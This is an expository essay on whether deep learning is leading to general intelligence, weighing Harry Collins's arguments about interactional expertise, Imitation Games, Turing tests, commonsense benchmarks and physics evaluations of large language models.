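The test is an imperfect measure of general intelligence. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the second version's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, hardly more than AlexNet, reached 35.69% after training from scratch. Neither system is a plausible candidate for general intelligence, so a middling score is weak evidence of it. Scores near 100% on unfamiliar games are much stronger evidence, since nobody had trained the models on those games, but the games are small and have definite rules. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether a system can come up with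 new ideas.

### Seeing and reasoning scored apart

Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities separately, each out of 10, so their results can show whether perception and reasoning advance together, which a single score cannot. Their comparison of two OpenAI models covers the period in which LLMs learned to reason at length.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
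| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 had gained 30 points, including 10 in sight and hearing and 13 in mathematics and reasoning. It scored full marks in mathematics but still less than half marks in vision.

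The profile also shows what had not improved. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, because its weights do not change when people use it and it starts each conversation almost afresh. The ARC-AGI-3 results point to the same weakness a year later. Outside software can partly compensate by keeping notes and earlier reasoning, but this is not the same as learning from experience. The models have otherwise changed so much since 2025 that the profile's scores no longer show what the best ones can do.

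### What follows for tasks, method and ingredients

The claim that progress on perception tasks leads to general intelligence has little support, because the systems that were best at vision did not lead progress in reasoning. The models that prove theorems learned to do so through text, and their vision caught up later. Veo 3 is a partial exception, because a model that got better at predicting video also got better at solving mazes. But predicting what happens next is a much richer task than labeling a photograph.

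The claim about method has held up far better than most critics expected in 2018, provided that "the method" means training large networks by backpropagation on a great deal of data. It does not hold for the specific method that won the ImageNet contest, because more labelled pictures and convolutional layers would never have produced Claude. Developers had to make large additions, including a different design, a different source of data and, for reasoning, a different kind of feedback, but these all extended the original approach instead of replacing it. The method now also works on proofs, where every step must be exactly right, which are very far from the tasks with many noisy cues to which Krizhevsky and colleagues had limited their claim. The method's present limit seems to be work whose quality nobody can check quickly, such as designing a useful experiment.

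Whether perception is a necessary ingredient of general intelligence depends on what the machine is meant to do. Good sight has turned out to be unnecessary for research mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that perception is the foundation of thought. Even if the text a machine learns from depends on its writers' eyesight, the machine needs only their descriptions. The modest claim still holds, because a system that cannot follow a line or judge where a cup is cannot do everything a person can. For robots and much ordinary work on a screen, progress in perception is still progress on a necessary part.

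## Whether social understanding can be learned from writing

Harry Collins holds that people acquire a group's collective tacit knowledge only by taking part in its life. But his research suggests that conversation is enough, because people can learn to talk about an activity as well as those who do it, without doing it themselves. This is a difficulty for Collins as a critic of AI, because if people can acquire a group's understanding through language alone, a machine trained on language may acquire it too. Sight and a body would then matter less than many people assume.

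### Talking like a physicist

Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. By the late 1990s he was joining in their technical discussions, although he could not do the calculations, build the apparatus or contribute to papers. This ability was his first example of interactional expertise. The physicists also have contributory expertise, the ability to do the work and add to it.

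*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins claimed that the physicists did not yet know enough about noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish answered that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already brought the noise down far enough, and that the big detectors would gain the rest of the sensitivity simply by being a hundred times longer. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the amount of light in the detector. It had not, and the big detectors would need it. Barish readily agreed that power recycling could bring noise of its own, though he regarded such noise as a matter of hard work rather than a fundamental problem. Collins thinks that a reader who can follow Barish's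 argument but could not have come up with the question about power recycling has less interactional expertise than he himself had.

Collins later tested this expertise. A physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins. As Collins (2016) reports in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, seven could not tell which was which, and two picked him as the real physicist. The test excluded mathematics and personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and the organisers edited out obvious differences in style. It was therefore a fairly narrow test of whether he understood the physics.

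In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins took a harder test. He and several other people answered eight new questions, and judges marked each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who had written it. The highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
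| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated one another, and well above the astronomers. The social scientists, who knew little about the subject, gave everyone similar marks. The result of such a test therefore depends on how well the judges know the subject, which matters a great deal when testing machines.

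Collins also marked the answers himself and thought the physicists had got one wrong, about why a future detector should be underground. He believed the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, and with it the air's gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view about ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground mattered more. He took his mistake as evidence that interactional expertise goes out of date without constant contact. An LLM has the same problem once its training ends, although it can partly compensate by looking up recent papers.

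### The Imitation Game

Collins's tests were versions of the Imitation Game, which he and his colleagues at Cardiff University developed from the party game that inspired the Turing test. In the party game, a man pretends to be a woman, and a judge tries to tell him from a real woman by asking written questions. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes the research version, in which the judge and one player belong to the same group and the other player is an outsider pretending to belong. Judges make up their own questions, usually six to eight, about experiences they believe only members of their group have.

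The result is a pass rate. If R is the number of right guesses, W the number of wrong ones and T the total, including "don't know", then

pass rate = 1 − (R − W)/T

When judges do no better than chance, R equals W and the pass rate is 100%. When they are always right, it is 0%.

Blind people who pretended to be sighted had a pass rate of 86%, while sighted people who pretended to be blind had a pass rate of 13%. If no judge had answered "don't know", the judges would have been right 57% of the time about the blind pretenders and about 93% of the time about the sighted ones. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to immersion, because blind people have spent their whole lives listening to sighted people talk, whereas sighted people seldom hear blind people talk about their own experience. The researchers had chosen people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting this hard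 case to show the limits of what language can teach. Collins and Evans write that they were "genuinely surprised" when it did not.

Colour-blind people did well for the same reason. In a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), the researchers report that judges could not distinguish them from people with normal colour vision. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the 2006 paper on this work, contrasts such well-socialised speakers with people who lack the right immersion, whom judges can pick out. For example, people without perfect pitch rarely hear those who have it discuss what it is like, so they struggle to pretend to have it.

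*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out some statistical weaknesses in the blind and sighted games. Some people played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent, which can make a finding look more certain than it is. Some judges may also have asked harder questions than others. In a new version, eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then judged the transcripts one at a time. Arsal and colleagues again found evidence that people acquire a group's tacit knowledge by immersion, though the judges could not ask questions of their own.

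Collins and Evans go further with the strong interactional hypothesis, which states that someone who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They present this as a bold conjecture, and it is hard to test on people. Someone who fails may simply not have had enough conversation. Someone who passes may also have learned from other experience, as a blind person does by handling cups, climbing stairs and waiting at crossings. An LLM trained only on text avoids this second problem because it cannot have learned from anything else. But it learned from writing, while Collins's evidence is about conversation.

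### Whether the body or the group matters

Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1967 that computers must have bodies to be intelligent. In one of his examples, people know what a chair is because their knees bend in a way that lets them sit on it. Dreyfus thought that a machine without such a body could not share this understanding.

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and had never used her hands for everyday tasks, yet she spoke fluently and knew a great deal about the world. She told Sacks that all her reading had been through talking books and people reading to her. Much of what she knew therefore came from writing, though she heard it in a human voice.

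Collins sided with Lenat for a different reason. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argued that a language depends on the bodies of the group that speaks it, but an individual can learn it without having that kind of body. Someone who cannot hold a racket can still learn from tennis players what the game is like. Collins applied the same idea to Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. A society of lions would have no word for a chair, but a talking lion cub raised among people would learn about chairs from them, even though its legs are not suited to sitting in one.

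Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that this was crucial. Dreyfus also maintained that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at a high level. Collins thought this plainly false and argued that modern societies could not function if it were true. The manager of a large scientific project, for example, has to make sensible decisions about the work of dozens of specialists but can have done only one or two of their jobs.

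Collins has the stronger argument about coaches and managers, but Madeleine is weaker evidence than he first claimed. Sacks was mainly interested in how she learned to use her hands at sixty, and did not test how much she understood. Collins and Evans accept that Sacks's account is an unreliable source for their purpose. They also now think their strong hypothesis needs changing, because some conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

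In 2020 Collins conceded more to Dreyfus. He argued that a learner needs a suitable brain as well as immersion, since pets never learn to join in the conversations around them, and that human brains evolved together with human bodies. Unlike a computer, Madeleine had inherited such a brain. Collins left open whether engineers could build an equivalent, and whether it would need some basic bodily senses, such as a sense of movement or of up and down. He wrote that deep learning was promising but "not there yet".

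LLMs have since become fluent without a body or an evolutionary history, which answers part of this question. Baum's survey of AI researchers had suggested the same answer, but it covered only 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. LLMs do borrow their fluency from writers who have bodies, as Dreyfus could object, but by Collins's account Madeleine borrowed hers in the same way. Collins wrote in 2024 that his field had to be seen, in one way, as "a friend" of the new AI, because the field stresses how much people learn through language. At other times he has asked for more than language. Baum notes that the 2018 book even considers whether robots might need to do something like eating, since people form bonds over meals.

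### Cricket and pronouns

Collins's 2018 book offered tests that the machines of the time failed. In one, Google Translate garbled the cricket sentence "I field at short leg" when translating it into French and back. Going through Chinese instead produced "I'm on short legs". When Baum tried Chinese again in 2020, the result was "I am in short leg field".

This sentence is no longer difficult. A current LLM can explain that "short leg" is a fielding position close to the batter, and can keep the English term in a French translation, as a French writer on cricket would. LLMs learn from many languages, so English writing about cricket can make up for how little there is in French.

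The test was also less informative than it looked, because Hindi commentators use the English words "short leg". A program could translate the sentence into Hindi and back correctly by copying the sounds, without knowing what a fielder does. A sociologist could still object that fielding positions are easy to learn from writing, since thousands of web pages explain them. Terms used by only one club or laboratory would be a harder test.

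Winograd schemas, the puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, have a similar history. Hector Levesque and other researchers proposed them as an alternative to the Turing test because solving them seemed to require common sense. At a 2016 contest in New York, the best program got 58% right, while guessing would have scored about 45%. Collins recalls that AI companies either refused to take part or did abysmally. Three years later, neural networks were scoring about 90% on the original puzzles.

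Some of this improvement came from shortcuts, since one possible answer is often more strongly associated with the other words in the sentence. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 similar puzzles from which they had filtered out many that a program could solve by such associations. The best networks then scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how much of the collection they trained on, while people scored 94%. In 2023 GPT-4 reached 87.5% after seeing five examples. So shortcuts had inflated the earlier scores, but the harder test set programs back by only a few years. Winograd schemas mostly require knowledge that nearly every adult shares, such as that a large object does not fit into a small container, and they hardly test the specialised knowledge that separates one group from another.

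### Five minutes with a stranger

A conversation is a better test of social understanding, because a judge can follow up on an answer. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test with 284 participants, some students and the rest recruited online. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

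Judges chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, over the real person in 73% of its games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Both models had instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that character, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama.

Collins's formula puts these results on the same scale as the human Imitation Games. Since the judges had to choose, the pass rate is twice the share of games the machine won. A rate above 100% means that judges picked the pretender more often than the real thing.

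| Pretender | Pretending to be | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | Blind | 13% |
| Blind people | Sighted | 86% |
| Collins, first test | A gravitational-wave physicist | 122% |
| GPT-4o | A person | 42% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | A person | 46% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | A person | 72% |
| Llama 3.1, with character | A person | 112% |
| GPT-4.5, with character | A person | 146% |

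The pass rate for Collins is based on nine judges, seven of whom were undecided, so it is far less certain than the others. The games also differ in what the judges asked. Blind and sighted judges asked about experiences the pretender could not have had, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk.

ELIZA's score also suggests that some judges were easy to fool. The program works largely by turning the user's statements back into questions, but it did slightly better than GPT-4o. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" to explain why people disagree about whether LLMs have passed. An ordinary user who chats with one may have no reason to doubt it, while an expert looking for weaknesses may find them. Rapaport adds that there is no single Turing test, so a better question is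 whether a system passes many tests with many judges.

Collins's physics test supports the complaint about judges, since the social scientists there could not tell a specialist from an outsider. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Jones and Bergen, because their judges were assessing ordinary conversation. They may have known little about AI, but all had a lifetime's experience of talking to people. If that counts as expertise, the machines fooled experts, though only in five-minute conversations.

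The invented character is harder to interpret because a sociologist could object that Jones and Bergen supplied the social judgement by working out what sort of person would seem convincing in a short chat. But the instructions could not list the right reply to every message, so the model still had to work out how such a person would respond. Human players in the Imitation Game also know whom to imitate. Without instructions, the two models mainly lacked a reason to behave like a particular person, since developers train them to sound like helpful assistants.

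### Norms and common sense

In 2025 Pontus Strimling and colleagues tested social knowledge more directly by asking LLMs to predict how appropriate people find a behaviour in a given setting, using 555 everyday scenarios. They then compared how close the models and individual people came to the average human rating. GPT-4.5 came closer than every human participant. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of people, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

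Collins distinguishes actions that stay the same from actions whose right performance depends on the setting. The models had learned from training data how the setting changes what people consider right, at least well enough to predict a rating. This ability is a substantial part of what Collins thought a machine would lack without socialisation.

The comparison does favour the models, however. Suppose three people rate laughing at a job interview 2, 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale. The average is 4, and a model that answers 4 is closer to it than any of their ratings, although none of them has misunderstood anything. The average simply smooths out their individual views. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, which suggests that their training shares some blind spots. Norms also differ between groups, so an average can describe what Americans in general think of swearing, for example,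 and still be wrong about a building site or a convent.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reports much worse results for LLMs. The study used 4,407 statements, from "A grain of sand is very small" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Each of 2,046 people rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. Thirty-five LLMs answered the same two questions about every statement.

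Each person or model received one score for agreeing with the majority and another for predicting it. The final score was the square root of their product, so someone who agreed with the majority on 80% of statements and predicted it on 85% would get about 82%. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the people. But 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person, and Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third of the people.

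Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they took this to mean that 90% of its imaginary people agreed. They then compared how widely shared each statement was in this population with the human figures. The figures from two random halves of the real people had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. The best models' figures had a correlation of 0.43 with the human figures, and GPT-4o's only 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, as if everyone held the same opinion. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this comes from the later stage of training, which rewards a model for settling on one good answer.

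This result supports the sociologists more strongly than the study of norms does. Common sense varies from person to person, and a model that has learned the most acceptable answer may not capture who disagrees with it. Almost all the models also did better on statements about the physical world than on those about social life. But people agree less about social statements, so a model has less of a common view to learn.

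The study has limits that make it a poor guide to what LLMs can do now. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. The test recorded only whether each model favoured "yes" or "no", so the models had no chance to reason. The majorities could also be very small. Of the 21 people who rated the statement about showing up, 12 agreed, so the "right" answer would have reversed if two of them had changed their minds. Claude 3 Opus lost marks for disagreeing with the statement even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree, a combination that would seem sensible in a person.

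### Colour without sight

Knowledge of colour is a good test of the limits of language because it seems to require sight. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers asked blind and sighted people what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to match. The blind participants sometimes named different colours, but they reasoned in much the same way as the sighted participants. For instance, both groups expected two lemons to match more reliably than two cars, because a lemon's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, while a buyer can choose a car's colour.

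The experiment shows that language conveys some kinds of knowledge better than others. Sighted people learn that a particular fruit is yellow by looking at it and rarely say so, but they talk about why things have the colours they do. A learner who depends on language can therefore understand why things have their colours without knowing the colour of a particular fruit.

LLMs show a similar ability. In 2023 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked several GPT models how similar pairs of colours were, identifying each colour by the six-character code that web designers use. The models' answers correlated with people's and reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the rainbow. GPT-4, which had trained on pictures as well as text, did not do consistently better on vision than models trained on text alone. Russian has separate basic words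 for light and dark blue where English has one, and GPT-4 divided up the colours accordingly when it answered in Russian.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could place violet close to red by comparing the numbers in their color codes. Each code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen should mix, and violet contains some red. Comparing codes does not explain the difference between Russian and English, however, which has to come from how people use the words.

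Collins's theory of interactional expertise predicts this evidence. A text-only model is in much the same position as a colour-blind person who has heard about colours all their life. Language has given both an understanding of colour without the ability to see it, so neither can pick out ripe tomatoes by colour. The evidence weakens Dreyfus's view and the strong claim that perception is the foundation of understanding.

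### A paper that nobody read

If LLMs have interactional expertise, they may still lack contributory expertise. Back of Mind's *faking versus making* asks whether a machine trained on an enormous literature could handle situations outside it. According to the post, mathematics is likely to be an exception, because a mathematician can get from known results to new ones by logic alone. LLMs have now contributed major proofs, so the distinction between the two kinds of expertise no longer separates people from machines in mathematics. The post suggests that the distinction matters more in fields where authorities disagree and current results may later prove wrong.

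Gravitational-wave physics was such a field. Joseph Weber had pioneered it, but his claims to have detected the waves had lost almost all credibility by 1996, when he published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that only he had read it. They had decided that nothing Weber published was worth reading. Yet the paper looked respectable, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening used by the server where physicists post their work.

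Collins lost some of this kind of judgement when he saw less of the physicists. After physicists first detected a gravitational wave in September 2015, he went through 104 emails from two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them, whereas a few years earlier he might have known 40. He could follow the technical points but often could not tell how seriously to take them. He concluded that the meaning of written words depends on earlier dealings between people.

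This is a stronger objection to learning from text than those about bodies or cricket. It applies even to a reader who understands every sentence of a paper, because the missing information is who wrote the paper and what colleagues think of them. But that information is sometimes written down elsewhere. Collins has described in several books how Weber lost credibility, and an LLM trained on accounts of this can report that physicists stopped believing him. A screening program that examined only the paper did not have those accounts. The objection is therefore strongest when a community has reached a judgement that nobody has yet written down.

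## Whether models can answer questions nobody has written about

Collins and Thorne argued in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in April 2026 that LLMs seem to grow cleverer because the human writing they learn from keeps improving. In their account, people discuss a new problem and write down their conclusions, and later models learn the answer from that writing. If this is right, LLMs should fail on questions nobody has written about, including judgements a community has not yet written down, and their rising scores are no sign that general intelligence is on the way.

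Collins and Thorne make a weak and a strong version of this claim. In places, they accept that better designs, larger networks and better training also improve LLMs, and claim only that new writing can explain sudden improvements on particular kinds of question. That is hard to deny. But they also write that LLMs "seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer", and that LLMs fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question.

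The objection bears on whether deep learning leads to general intelligence only in its strong form, that models cannot answer questions nobody has written about. That form is already hard to defend. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve a model's contest mathematics, the gain came from the model's own attempts at problems, not from new human writing.

### From conversation to textbooks

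The argument starts from an account of how scientific knowledge forms. A new idea comes from one person or a few, and most new ideas are useless. Specialists who know and trust one another argue about the idea, mostly in conversation or by email. They publish some of their conclusions in preprints and journal articles, most of which hardly anyone reads. If the idea survives, the disagreement gradually shrinks until outsiders can rely on the result.

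LLMs learn from what specialists write as they work out an idea, so they learn the idea late. Once specialists nearly agree, most of the text supports the same answer, and an LLM should answer soundly. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked a panel of LLMs whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered that there is no link. While specialists are still arguing, there is little text and it is contradictory, and at the very beginning there is almost none.

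An outsider also has to work out what kind of science a text belongs to. Dissidents who cannot accept a consensus sometimes start their own journals, which look normal to outsiders. Physicists who reject relativity have done this. There is also a preprint server for unorthodox work called viXra, named after the standard physics server, arXiv, spelled backwards.

For a 2014 study of how specialists recognise such work, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a university physics professor argued that the standard detectors, which send light through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. One of the physicists replied that the paper was professionally done and that its author knew how to write a scientific paper. They still decided not to follow it up.

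Collins listed eight reasons. His own was that training had taught the physicists where to direct their attention. The physicists gave the other seven. Something about the style was wrong. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never come across this article or a similar one by him. He had little record of scientific achievement. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of writers and citations. Finally, the paper was a typical attack on relativity, and physicists had long ago stopped taking those seriously.

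Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgements as tacit, and think people acquire them by talking in small groups of experts. But some of the evidence is written down elsewhere, such as who cites a journal and what else an author has published, as with Joseph Weber's unread paper. Collins and Thorne concede that LLMs might arrive at similar criteria from text, but object that a statistical measure of importance would also exclude every radical new idea, because new ideas are rare at first.

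The physicists' own reasons have the same weakness, since a neglected genius might also be an unknown author in an unknown journal. One of them mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Belonging to the group matters most when experts make an exception. When Weber claimed that his type of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone believed, physicists gave the idea some attention because he had earned their respect.

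### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne test their account with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks box A from three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because box A still has the one-in-three chance of containing the car that it had at the start, so box B now has a two-in-three chance.

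In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching, even though the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later, it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed the glass doors online or that developers had added the answer by hand, but they offer no direct evidence of either.

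Collins tried a variation that fits his and Thorne's explanation badly. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where they were. ChatGPT handled this perfectly. It is unlikely that anyone had written about this version, so an LLM that depended on existing solutions should have failed. Collins and Thorne admit that how it succeeded "remains a puzzle". The obvious explanation is that the model had learned something more general than the answer to Fraser's question. It had learned that a clue to where the car is changes the problem.

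They then invented a puzzle that no one could have discussed. After an apocalypse, the few survivors agree to play the Monty Hall game with one car and two goats. A contestant picks box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant must decide whether to switch. They gave this puzzle to 20 LLMs in late April 2025, and all 20 advised switching to box B. Seven of the answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might affect what the contestant wanted. Claude's answer referred to a world with limited resources but still concluded that "the math remains the same".

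Collins and Thorne also put the question to people and kept ten of their answers. All ten considered that a goat might be worth more than a car, because a survivor could milk or eat it and might have no petrol. Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one, compared with one in three for box B. One person found an even better answer, which was to take the goat the host had just revealed in box C.

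### What the goat test measured

Collins and Thorne's experiment was small. They received 14 replies from people and excluded four, two because they gave no reason and two because they argued about the original puzzle instead. Even if all four count as failures, 10 of 14 people thought of the goat's value, compared with none of the 20 LLMs. The LLMs were not all independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

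A more serious problem is that Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the new question, but gave the LLMs only the new version. Someone who has just heard the standard answer and then gets the same puzzle with an apocalypse added will suspect that the apocalypse matters. A fair comparison would have given both groups the same introduction.

The question is also ambiguous because it doesn't say what the contestant wants to win. The survivors have agreed to play the Monty Hall game, in which the car is the prize, so the LLMs' advice is correct on one reasonable reading, but they made the mistake of overlooking the other. Three of the ten people also mentioned that the usual logic would apply to a contestant who still wanted the car.

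Noticing an odd detail and asking why the speaker included it is a social skill, closely related to what Collins calls repair. The LLMs of April 2025 did not show this skill on the puzzle, even those that reason before they answer, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1. But a single puzzle is weak evidence about how models handle new questions in general.

Collins and Thorne report no later round of tests. Their paper is now on the web, including the puzzle and all ten human answers, so a pass by a model from December 2026 would prove little. The model could have learned the answer from the paper, or it could have become better at noticing odd details. A failure would go against their prediction that LLMs would soon pass, but they could still take it as a sign that LLMs do not understand the social world.

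Unpublished puzzles would make a better test. An experimenter could rewrite fifty famous puzzles so that one detail changes what the people in them want, keep the new versions offline, and give them to each new generation of models. If scores rose, new writing about these versions could not be the reason, because there would be none. The ARC-AGI-3 games come close to this design, and LLMs' scores on them have risen steeply, but the games have fixed rules and do not require understanding what people want.

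### When there is too much writing

Collins and Thorne also describe overshadowing, a failure with the opposite cause. People have written so much about a standard problem that an LLM gives the standard answer even when someone has changed the question.

Their examples come from the writer Nikhil Anand. In the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a radioactive substance that has an even chance of triggering its death. Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%. He also changed the old puzzle about a farmer who has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Anand's farmer had only a goat and needed only one crossing, but GPT-4o still produced a complicated plan with a return trip.

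People make similar mistakes. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know the ark was Noah's. Overshadowing is also a kind of shortcut learning, because the familiar wording usually goes with the familiar answer.

Collins and Thorne remark that overshadowing could also explain the apocalypse result. This possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because it would change what the result shows. Plenty of people have written about disasters, food shortages and the uses of a goat, so the LLMs probably had the knowledge they needed. They may have failed because so much has been written about the famous Monty Hall puzzle, rather than because too little has been written about the new version. If so, LLMs should do better on equally new questions that do not resemble anything famous.

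### Questions from a specialist

Collins found less artificial questions in gravitational-wave physics. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs about matters that rarely come up in writing on the subject.

One question was whether the detectors could pick up a symmetrical "breathing" wave, which would stretch and squeeze space equally in all directions perpendicular to its path. A detector such as LIGO compares the lengths of two arms at right angles. If a breathing wave came from directly overhead, both arms would change by the same amount, leaving no difference to measure. The LLMs mostly gave a bland description of how such detectors work. Some answered that the wave would be undetectable, and some made bizarre suggestions because they overlooked that nobody can turn a detector with arms kilometres long, or that nobody knows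 beforehand when or from where a wave will arrive.

In the other test, LLMs had to write up a supposed discovery for a physics journal. According to the prompt, LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling towards each other. This is impossible for two reasons. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and the black hole is so heavy that the waves would have too low a frequency for LIGO to detect. Only one or two of the LLMs identified the first problem, and none identified the second.

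These failures are weaker evidence for the importance of conversation than they seem, because an LLM could have caught the second mistake with a calculation from published physics. For a black hole that does not spin, the frequency just before the final plunge is about 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in suns. For 1,010 solar masses this gives about 4 hertz, and LIGO detects very little below 10 hertz. However, the LLMs were following a prompt that asked for an article rather than a check.

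By contrast, ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 did well on six basic questions, such as whether gravitational waves exist and whether LIGO has detected them. Two physicists marked its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10, with an average of 7.9. This fits the idea that LLMs do best on settled matters. But the basic questions were also simple and direct, while the hard ones contained traps, so the difference in results could be due to difficulty rather than to whether people had written about the questions.

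In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Robert Evans and Paul Newbury sorted such mistakes into 13 kinds. Three concern an LLM's failure to assess its own knowledge, four concern its dealings with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes two of the ideas behind the classification. Children acquire a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when evidence is good enough and when to admit that they do not know. LLMs instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even without a reliable basis.

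The response imperative describes the article about the impossible black hole well. The classification is less convincing as an explanation, because it traces all 13 kinds of failure to one cause, that LLMs get their information differently from people. The way developers train LLMs could also be the cause, as it could be for the books that ChatGPT invented for Collins. Developers could change that training without giving an LLM anything like a childhood.

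### Fifty unpublished calculations

A much larger test of the claim that LLMs fail on new questions came in October 2026. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. Each had an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and, as far as they knew, not publicly available. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality much longer.

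In one problem, an AI agent had to find the Page time for a particular model of a black hole in four dimensions. The Page time is roughly when information starts to come back out of an evaporating black hole. A published paper treats a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to know or find that paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program that solves them without failing at two awkward points. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

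| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The agents had no hints from people, and GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost less than three dollars each on average. Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems, but the experts rechecked and found that its answers were right and their own solutions contained subtle errors. A system that could only repeat what people had worked out would be unlikely to solve problems that the experts had gotten wrong.

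Collins and Thorne write that LLMs match doctoral students at searching the literature but not at original thought. The results support the first part of this claim. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from published papers, yet the agents did almost as well without the web, so they had evidently memorised a great deal of physics. But for these 50 problems the literature contained the methods and not the answers, and the best agents could work out the answers from the methods.

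Some of the mistakes look like overshadowing. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Even Opus took the starting conditions for one problem from a related paper when it could search the web, although the question specified different ones. It did not make this mistake without web access. Overshadowing still happens, but the strongest models now avoid it in most calculations of this kind.

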